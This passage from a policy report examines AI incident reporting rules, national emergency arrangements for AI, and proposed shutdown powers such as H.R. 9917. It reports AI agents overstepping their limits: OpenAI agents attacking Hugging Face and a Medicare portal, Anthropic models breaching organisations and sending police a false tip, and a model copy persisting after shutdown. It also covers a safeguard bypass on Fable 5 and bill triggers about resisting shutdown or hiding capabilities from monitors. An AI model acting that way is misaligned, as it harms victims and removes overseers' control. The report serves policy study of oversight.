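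Britain is at an earlier stage. Ministers are looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, in connection with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill now before the House of Lords.

### Deciding in advance what counts as an incident

All of these rules require someone at the developer to judge whether an event qualifies, perhaps in the middle of the night. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers do most of that thinking before they release a system.

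The developer would start by writing a national security case, a structured argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk to national security once the public can use it. The top claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, for example that the model cannot help a technically able person without cybersecurity training to find and exploit software flaws. Each narrower claim rests on evidence from tests, such as a trial in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it.

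An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert intercept communications at critical infrastructure, and then finds somebody using it to do that at an electricity substation. The developer must report this even if the power never goes off. Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's wording about events that "could plausibly" cause serious harm, because an on-call team with no expert on water systems may not know what could plausibly go wrong at a water treatment plant.

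Under the process Ortega describes, a developer has 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, through an always-staffed phone line or a form sent to an always-monitored inbox. The agency coordinates containment where necessary. Once the danger has passed, it may examine the model and the developer's records to find the cause, and may require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega takes these elements from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. In 2024, for instance, an American nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

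The scheme gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable events. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. How much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim is undecided, which could lead to long legal disputes.

A bigger problem since the summer of 2026 is that the proposal covers only systems that the public can use, whereas the agents in this year's best-known incidents were mostly in developers' own tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the cases earlier, to cover internal use. After the Hugging Face incident, that option looks like the part that would have mattered most.

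### What the deadlines would have changed in 2026

The table shows the latest date by which a developer would have had to report each incident under each deadline, if a law had covered them all. Each deadline is counted from the day the developer knew of the incident.

| What the developer discovered | Date | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
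| Agents had taken over an internal OpenAI service | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July | 7 July | 6 July | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July |
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 22 July | 21 July | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models had breached three organisations | 24 July | 8 August | 27 July | 26 July | 25 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
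| An OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal | By 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 14 August | 13 August | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| An Anthropic model had sent police a false tip | 28 September | 13 October | 1 October | 30 September | 29 September | Police heard on 7 October |

A reporting deadline would have made the largest difference in the Medicare breach. The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would have brought the report two weeks sooner, and a 48-hour deadline would have brought it nearly four weeks sooner. But under SB 53 the report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's. The law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, and does not mention foreign governments.

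Shorter deadlines would also have helped a little with the false tip, which Anthropic disclosed to the police well within 15 days of finding it. Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's public announcement came as fast as the strictest deadline would have required. An earlier report, about the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July, might have helped. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have reached officials by 8 July, three days before the attack began. Moran's seven-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after it ended. To get that warning, a government would have needed a short deadline, a duty to report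 near misses and a law that covered internal tests. It would also have needed OpenAI's staff to see that the takeover was more than a technical fault, and an official willing to ask whether the tests should restart.

### Too many reports, or too few

If developers must report every near miss, officials may overlook a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. Ortega replies that clear criteria, limited to national security, keep false positives down. Deadlines can also sort reports by urgency. American nuclear operators, for example, must notify their regulator within deadlines that range from one to 24 hours, depending on severity.

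The worry seems manageable for now, judging by the numbers from 2026. A small office could read OpenAI's hundred-odd notices and METR's 44 cases in a year, although the total will probably grow as companies deploy more agents. Services Australia was slow to open OpenAI's email because it had gone to the wrong inbox, a problem that a dedicated channel would have solved. Reports of near misses can also wait, since much of their value is in showing, in Hoefer's words, "what nearly fails repeatedly".

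Companies may instead report too little. Hoefer notes that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps investigators. Developers have reason to think about this, because California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in the same week that Newsom's panel reported. GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbour" schemes, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection would have to be narrow, or a developer could escape the consequences of reckless testing by reporting quickly.

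### Who should have to report?

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that the UK's plans contain no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She told ITPro that any reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. The events of 2026 support her objection, since most of the known victims learned of the intrusions from the developer. Even a victim that spots an intruder may not know that it is an AI agent, or whose agent it is. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers.

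A duty on frontier developers alone would leave a different gap, because it would miss incidents involving other models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can run such a model on their own machine, where its developer can't see what it does. SB 53 only encourages reports about models behind the frontier, though California acknowledged in the law's findings that these may pose catastrophic risks in future. Victims might be the only people able to report a worm like this, so a government needs to place reporting duties on both frontier developers and victims.

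### After the report arrives

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, notes that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan governs what happens in the United States when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The reporting laws don't fill that gap. SB 53 requires officials to review a developer's report but not to act on it. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, but it wouldn't make the people notified responsible for containing the system. In the invented hospital case, officials who received a prompt report would still have had to work out which agency was in charge.

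## Which governments have a plan and a team for AI emergencies?

China, the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union all have emergency arrangements that officials could extend to cover AI. Only China lists AI in its national emergency plan. None of the five has announced a standing team, with its own staff and budget, whose main job is handling AI emergencies. The people who would respond mostly work in cybersecurity agencies or in institutes that test models.

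A government needs a written plan that names AI, a leader chosen in advance and a scale for grading severity to be ready on paper for an AI emergency. Being ready in practice takes a paid team that has rehearsed together, and a government can have one kind of readiness without the other. China has more on paper for AI than Britain, but Britain has more people whose work is clearly about the most capable models.

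### China

China manages all kinds of emergencies under one system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI entered this system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up early warning and emergency response for AI.

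Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors write in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. This slightly overstates China's preparedness. The list makes AI an official hazard, but its wording concerns monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues describe no named leader or dedicated government unit for AI emergencies.

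Most of the detail in China's plan is in a guide from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which published a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. The guide has four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. It follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, but it is written for companies that offer generative AI services. TC260 asks them to invest in preparation, monitor their models continuously, respond quickly to incidents and review their own performance afterwards.

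In the invented hospital case, this would give the developer's staff a scale for deciding how serious the fault was. But the developer could not see the cancelled operations, so it might well choose too low a level. A severity scale works better if somebody who can see the harm also uses it.

TC260's guidance is not binding, and Chinese companies appear to do less than officials and industry bodies would like. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The binding rules mainly cover what happens before release. Since 2023, providers whose models could sway public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment, which covers areas such as discrimination, reliability and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation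 mostly targets harmful content and security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped.

In early 2026, after companies and local governments rapidly adopted an AI agent called OpenClaw, Chinese regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The industry ministry also issued a warning through its vulnerability database, and a state-backed industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and eliminate any risks they found.

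Several Chinese bodies can act quickly on an AI problem without waiting for a new law, but OpenClaw was only a small test of this. They warned people about the program and limited its use in state-controlled offices before it had done much damage. Nobody had to lead a response across hospitals, power companies and several provinces.

### American guidance, mostly for developers

The United States has no national emergency plan for AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed instead to add AI to the plans that responders already use. Under the plan, the standards institute NIST was to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment such as "fly-away kits", the portable gear that a response team takes to a site (quoted in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides by Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The plan also recommended that the cybersecurity agency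 CISA update its response playbooks, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Agencies' security chiefs would then have to coordinate with their chief AI officers and with CAISI, the federal centre for AI testing.

The main existing document is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which grades cyber incidents from 0 to 5. A draft update from CISA (2025) splits the work into repairing affected systems, pursuing the attacker, providing intelligence and supporting the victim's own response. These categories don't fit the incidents of 2026 well, because responders most need help from the developer of an escaped agent, which is neither an attacker nor, in the usual sense, a victim.

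NIST's staff saw this difficulty, and at a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for instance by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In the second, the AI system causes the harm through misuse or malfunction, possibly without a security breach. Cybersecurity plans already cover most of the first category, but the hospital case belongs in the second.

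More than 400 people took part in the workshop. They warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. They also found that cutting off one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure, because the same system can behave differently the next time. Often a vendor or cloud company holds the records and only it can make the repair, so participants wanted contracts requiring it to give notice and hand over evidence. The hospitals in the invented case had no contract with the developer.

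NIST published these findings in Internal Report 8621, along with next steps that have no deadlines. It plans to revise SP 800-61, the core federal guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that a Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and that a "possible" Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Only Part B would help with a week of failed hospital scheduling. NIST also plans a "community of interest" in which responders and companies can compare experiences and perhaps hold exercises.

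On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review groups the practices by stage.

| Stage | Number of practices | What the organisation running the agents should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Put controls in place, hold drills, use outside auditors, and start only when leaders accept the risk |
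| Detect | 2 | Watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring works |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve evidence and stop the activity |
| Recover | 1 | Confirm that containment works before restarting, and record the decision and remaining risk |
| Report | 3 | Inform affected parties, the government and, where required, the public |

The recovery practice addresses what went wrong at OpenAI in July, when agents were back on the internet a day after the tests restarted. Under the new guidance, the company should first have checked that its stronger controls would have caught the earlier incident.

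Under the agencies' definition of a "control incident", an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. This distinction makes sense for engineers studying why models misbehave, but it is less useful in the first hours of an emergency, when nobody may know whether an attacker is involved and the immediate steps are much the same either way. California's reporting law has a similar weakness.

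In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga makes a different complaint, that the guidance was not written for the victims. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of these victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, which is the situation the guidance covers. Mitiga has a commercial interest in selling help to such victims, but the complaint is fair, because a hospital or the operator of a state website needs to know what to do when somebody else's agent reaches its systems.

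The government also has a small role in the ten practices, mostly receiving notifications. ExecutiveGov notes that NIST counts the document as progress on the AI Action Plan. That is fair, but the document is written for developers and doesn't specify which federal official would lead a response or who would take the fly-away kit to the site.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has put the Super Intelligence Force in charge. Jay Clayton chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

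Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120 days it has to report. By that count, its report is due on 12 February 2027, about a week and a half later than if the 120 days ran from the task force's creation. At the first meeting, its members asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Stan reports, citing Bloomberg, that they did not discuss new laws or rules.

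The force's job is at least partly to improve incident response. Under its charter, it is to review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. The work may continue past 120 days, or a permanent agency may take it over.

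For now the force is a committee of people with other full-time jobs. Public accounts of its charter mention no staff or budget for responding to emergencies. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, so it could probably get a reluctant agency to cooperate faster than CAISI could. But a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

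The Justice Department announced a second task force, which includes the FBI, on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it organises investigations and lawsuits, sets enforcement priorities and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It could help find and prosecute the culprit in a case of deliberate misuse, but it is not set up to keep hospitals open.

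The think tank CNAS had described many of these gaps in November 2025. It found that a handful of companies held most of the expertise in advanced AI, and that the AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and legal authority. CNAS wanted CAISI to be the lead agency and to have enough money for the job. It recommended that the agencies responding to incidents work more closely together, that AI companies help update CISA's playbooks, and that officials hold regular tabletop exercises, in which they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. It also called for a way to review incidents and learn from them.

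A year later the results are mixed. The government has written guidance with some help from industry, and the White House has taken charge of coordination instead of giving it to CAISI (which NIST has renamed CAISSI, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence"). Reviews after an incident still depend on Congress. In September, Democratic Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but would not regulate.

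The United States has some practice. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) describes a large rehearsal of the national cyber response and found that established relationships are key to coordination in a technical, automated field. CISA also held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, which informed its playbook (CISA, 2025) on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about cyber incidents and weaknesses in AI systems. If the hospital agents were under attack, people who took part in these exercises would know some of the right people to call. It is much less clear that anyone would think to call them about an ordinary bad update.

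### Britain

Britain already has rules under which the Cabinet Office helps choose a lead department, and its general crisis framework applies whatever the cause. The lack of a separate AI plan therefore matters less there. In the hospital case, the health department would be the obvious lead, and the Cabinet Office would expect to settle that choice within hours.

They would still need to know what to do about the AI system. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital and culture department would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, Infosecurity Magazine reports. This suggests that ministers were not satisfied with the methods they had.

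The other measures mainly concern prevention and reporting. Three ministers will oversee the use of advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Staff have already used AI to find and fix more than 400 software flaws in a series of internal events. A separate monitoring service has helped cut the average time for fixing known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, will lead a programme to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due "soon".

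The plans had no timetable, as Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained. They did include amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which could create new duties and would allow proper reviews of serious incidents. Until Parliament passes them, officials have the same powers as before Narayan spoke. Infosecurity Magazine also found many details unsettled.

Britain's main advantage is that it employs people who study the most capable models. Their ability to help in a crisis depends partly on the American government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, and the British institute has only recently resumed its work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a failure in an American model shut down British services, the institute's staff might need access quickly while American officials were handling their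 own emergency. Testing models before release is also different work from containing one that thousands of organisations already use.

### Australia

Australia's crisis framework gives each type of hazard a leader, coordination arrangements and a national plan. The National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within this framework, but the framework does not include AI as a hazard. Grundy and Sadler argue that officials would probably fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

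They think using the cyber plan for an AI emergency would often be a mistake. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coached somebody through making a biological weapon would not affect any of these. A model that escaped its operator and copied itself might not either, since the harm would come from its own behaviour. Officials who used the cyber plan in such cases might put the wrong minister in charge and invite the wrong people to the first meeting.

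Grundy and Sadler published the article in The Strategist, run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, months before the Medicare breach became public. The breach supports part of their argument, because the AI Safety Institute heard of it four days after the Signals Directorate did. But the breach fit the definition of a cyber incident, and the Signals Directorate was a sensible agency to contact first. Much of the delay came from an email that went to the wrong inbox, and a new category of hazard would not have fixed that.

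There is also a case against giving AI emergencies their own category. An AI failure that shuts down hospitals is a health emergency, and one that cuts the power is an energy emergency, so the people who know how to restore those services should lead the response whatever the cause. A separate AI plan could confuse the response if it put a technology minister in charge of ambulance services.

Grundy and Sadler make a stronger case for arranging contacts and options in advance. Frontier developers, data centre operators and AI safety experts mostly do not know Australia's emergency managers, and they should not meet for the first time in a crisis. Grundy and Sadler's plan would set out what officials might ask for (such as rolling back a service or restricting access to a model), who could authorise each step, and what else it might break. It would bring the developers, operators and experts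 into the National Coordination Mechanism, which convenes governments and industry in a crisis. It would also need lines of communication abroad, because most of the relevant companies are foreign. Officials could add all of this to the existing framework and leave the usual ministers in charge.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's task force on AI-related cyber incidents could make such changes. But it covers only part of the problem, and its members could easily improve the cyber plan and do nothing about the biological case.

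### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models and is closer to a regulator than to an emergency service. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define tiers of risk, with at least one tier above what current models can do, and estimate when a future model might reach it. Officials could use those estimates to prepare before a dangerous capability arrives. The Code also grades incidents to some extent, by giving developers less time to report the worse ones, but governments cannot tell from these deadlines how large a response to mount.

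Europe would depend on national governments and its cyber-crisis arrangements to respond to an AI emergency. The NIS2 directive of 2022 set up EU-CyCLONe, a network through which national cyber-crisis officials coordinate. The directive treats an incident as large-scale if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two, which is close to the functional test for a mid-scale disaster. The Cyber Solidarity Act added a reserve of private security firms that governments can call on, and the EU's cybersecurity agency runs regular exercises.

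These arrangements exist in practice, but they share Australia's problem of definition. Under NIS2, an incident has to compromise data or the services that computer systems provide. The looping hospital agents might qualify, because the scheduling service failed, but a model that helped someone make a pathogen would not. Neither the cyber network nor the AI Office is set up to run a public health response. The AI Office might have information about the model and health ministries about the patients, so somebody would have to connect them.

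### How they compare

Governments often keep exercises secret, so the last column of the table is the least certain.

| | Does an emergency plan name AI? | Who would lead? | Severity scale | Standing team | Rehearsals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, on a list of hazards to monitor and prevent | No AI lead made public | Four levels, in guidance for companies | CNCERT, for cyber incidents | No AI exercise made public |
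| United States | No | Unclear; the Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy | For cyber incidents | CISA for cyber; CAISSI for testing and guidance | Cyber response, and two AI security exercises in 2024 |
| Britain | No separate AI plan; response methods in development | A lead department, with advice from the Cabinet Office | General crisis levels | National Cyber Security Centre; AI Security Institute for testing | No AI exercise made public |
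| Australia | No | Settled for cyber incidents, unclear for others | None for AI | Signals Directorate for cyber; AI Safety Institute for advice | No AI exercise made public |
| European Union | No | National governments; the AI Office deals with developers | For cyber incidents | National cyber teams, linked by EU-CyCLONe, and a private reserve | Regular cyber exercises |

Nearly all the staffed teams that could respond to an AI disaster are cybersecurity teams. If the disaster looked like a hacking attack, professionals who handle such attacks and have practised together would respond. Hospital managers or epidemiologists would be the first to see a disaster that began as a faulty update or an unusual cluster of infections, and they would have to work out for themselves that an AI system was involved and find someone who understood it.

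Most of the arrangements made specifically for AI have yet to be put into practice. China's guide gives companies a method but no government team to work with. The American practices are voluntary, and the guidance for harmful malfunctions is only a possibility. Britain has promised to develop a response, and Australia has promised to add AI to a framework that does not yet mention it.

Britain may be the best prepared of the five for an AI emergency that is not a cyberattack, because it has a settled way of deciding who leads the response and a government institute that knows the models. Its advantage is small, since the institute has no announced response role and could lose its access to the models. The United States has more expertise and is home to most of the important developers. But six hours into the hospital case, an official in Washington would still have to ask whether Clayton's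 force, CISA or the health department was in charge.

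## Can a government order a dangerous AI system shut down?

Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law for shutting down an AI system in an emergency, so officials in both countries would have to rely on laws meant for other purposes to give a developer orders. The European Commission has a legal power designed for AI models, but it is better suited to regulation than to emergency response.

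In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used older law to put export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company responded by cutting off every user. Members of Congress, California's governor and a British think tank have since proposed more direct powers or revived earlier proposals for them, but none is yet law.

### Powers that already exist

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. Because this power applies to the European market, it would be hard to use against a model that a developer was only running internally.

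Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's main emergency law, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and ordinary law would be too slow or too weak. Disruption to health services counts as damage to human welfare, so a British version of the hospital case would probably qualify. The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can. But ministers would be writing the rules for an AI shutdown during the crisis, and the company's servers would probably be in another country.

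American presidents have several emergency statutes, but none is well suited to shutting down a dangerous AI system. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block dealings with foreign interests, but only to meet a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put government orders first, which helps the government get things made but does little to help it shut down a system.

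State governors may have broader authority. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that many state emergency laws cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, many governors can suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor might try to use such a law against a data centre in the state, though legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind.

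### How Commerce took Fable 5 offline

In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had heard about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Without them, the model would find security weaknesses and show how to exploit them.

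The controls applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic brought the models back.

Accounts of the legal basis differ. National Law Review attributes that summer's forced withdrawals to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it. The order would be a poor basis for a ban because it expressly does not create a permit requirement. Export law is the better explanation. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, which would account for a restriction based on nationality.

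The Fable 5 suspension comes closer to official compulsion than any of the year's four incidents. It shows that a developer with a hosted model will obey a federal restriction and can do so quickly. The department restricted only some users, but everyone lost the service because the company could not tell those users from the rest.

It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because officials were worried about what somebody might do with the model and no disaster was under way. The same tool would be an odd fit for the hospital case, where the patients, hospitals and fault are all American. An official who tried it would be relying on the developer being unable to check nationality, and the pharmacies and ambulance dispatchers that use the model would lose access too.

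### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind one of the incident-reporting bills. Its two main provisions would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop their models and would allow the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order itself and that officials would get no direct access to its servers.

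The bill applies to a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. A model that goes on sale in January has earned nothing in the previous year, so on a literal reading the bill would not cover it until the following January at the earliest. DHS could fix this when it updates the definitions by rule, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that. Until then, a company could argue that its most capable model was exempt.

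DHS could give an order after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

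The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the order power as covering an AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself, however, requires DHS to determine that an incident "has occurred", so a dangerous capability is not enough. DHS therefore could not issue an order like the one against Fable 5 unless somebody could show that the model had already done one of the things on the bill's list. But three of the four items on that list require no harm, so DHS would not have to wait for casualties if a system had resisted a shutdown.

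None of these events counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and developers could hardly do it if every success gave DHS grounds to order a shutdown. But the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the agents also used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

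DHS could still argue that the exemption doesn't apply. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and agents that are breaking into another company's live systems are no longer in one. DHS could also point out that one of the models was already on the market. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the episode was a structured test that went wrong. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text, for instance by ending the exemption once a system reaches anything outside the test.

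#### What happens after an order

The secretary of homeland security would decide, through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could range from suspending one account to shutting down the model.

The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check this through audits, operating data or on-site inspection. That provision addresses a problem that arose in July, when OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on a family of models and then found another copy six days later.

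A developer could petition DHS within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. DHS would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

DHS could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would be roughly 15 times that. A much larger company might find it easier to pay. DHS would have to give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing the fine, but it could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could sue.

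The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Other proposals

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Because the power extends to development, it would let officials act earlier, possibly while a model is still in testing.

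The bill's reporting rules also treat tests differently than H.R. 9917 does. In *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the exception for a "designed evaluation" seems to apply only when a model deceives its developer, so a loss of control during a test would still count as a critical safety incident. Senate negotiators have separately discussed giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

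On 19 November three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this standard requires a judgement and does not specify what evidence would meet it.

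The same objection applies to the summary of California's plan, which came out a day earlier. The state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that California be able to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", in the Governor's words. Any bill based on it would have to define an emergency and name the official who decides. It should also specify whether that official must choose the least restrictive measure that works, how soon a court reviews the order, and who investigates afterwards.

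California's plan would make a shutdown order easier to carry out. Companies would have to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, and the protocols would have to be verified in advance. The plan would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. This cap would limit development and would need to be in place well before any emergency.

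Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with much tighter limits on the government. Politico obtained the draft, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes its contents. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* notes that no other agency could halt a model.

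Anthropic has an obvious interest here because it lost two models to a Commerce Department order in June. Under its draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate outline on 30 November that would let the government block models deemed unsafe after independent testing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

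The British proposal is the oldest of these. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published 34 recommendations for AI emergencies. As TIME described them, they would let ministers compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, warned that officials might try to use their existing powers in a crisis and find that they have little effect.

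CLTR assumes that Britain will not be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, so it recommends preparing for the consequences. This is sensible for a country with limited jurisdiction over the main developers. The power to demand information may be more valuable than the power to restrict access, because a minister who restricts a model without knowing what depends on it could easily make the disaster worse.

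| Proposal | Who would give the order | What would justify it | What could be stopped | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of homeland security | An incident that has already occurred | A commercial model, or some uses of it | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A company's AI development | Bill, under revision |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Dangerous models | Outline |
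| California plan | The state | "An emergency" | Models, and self-improvement beyond a cap | Recommendations |
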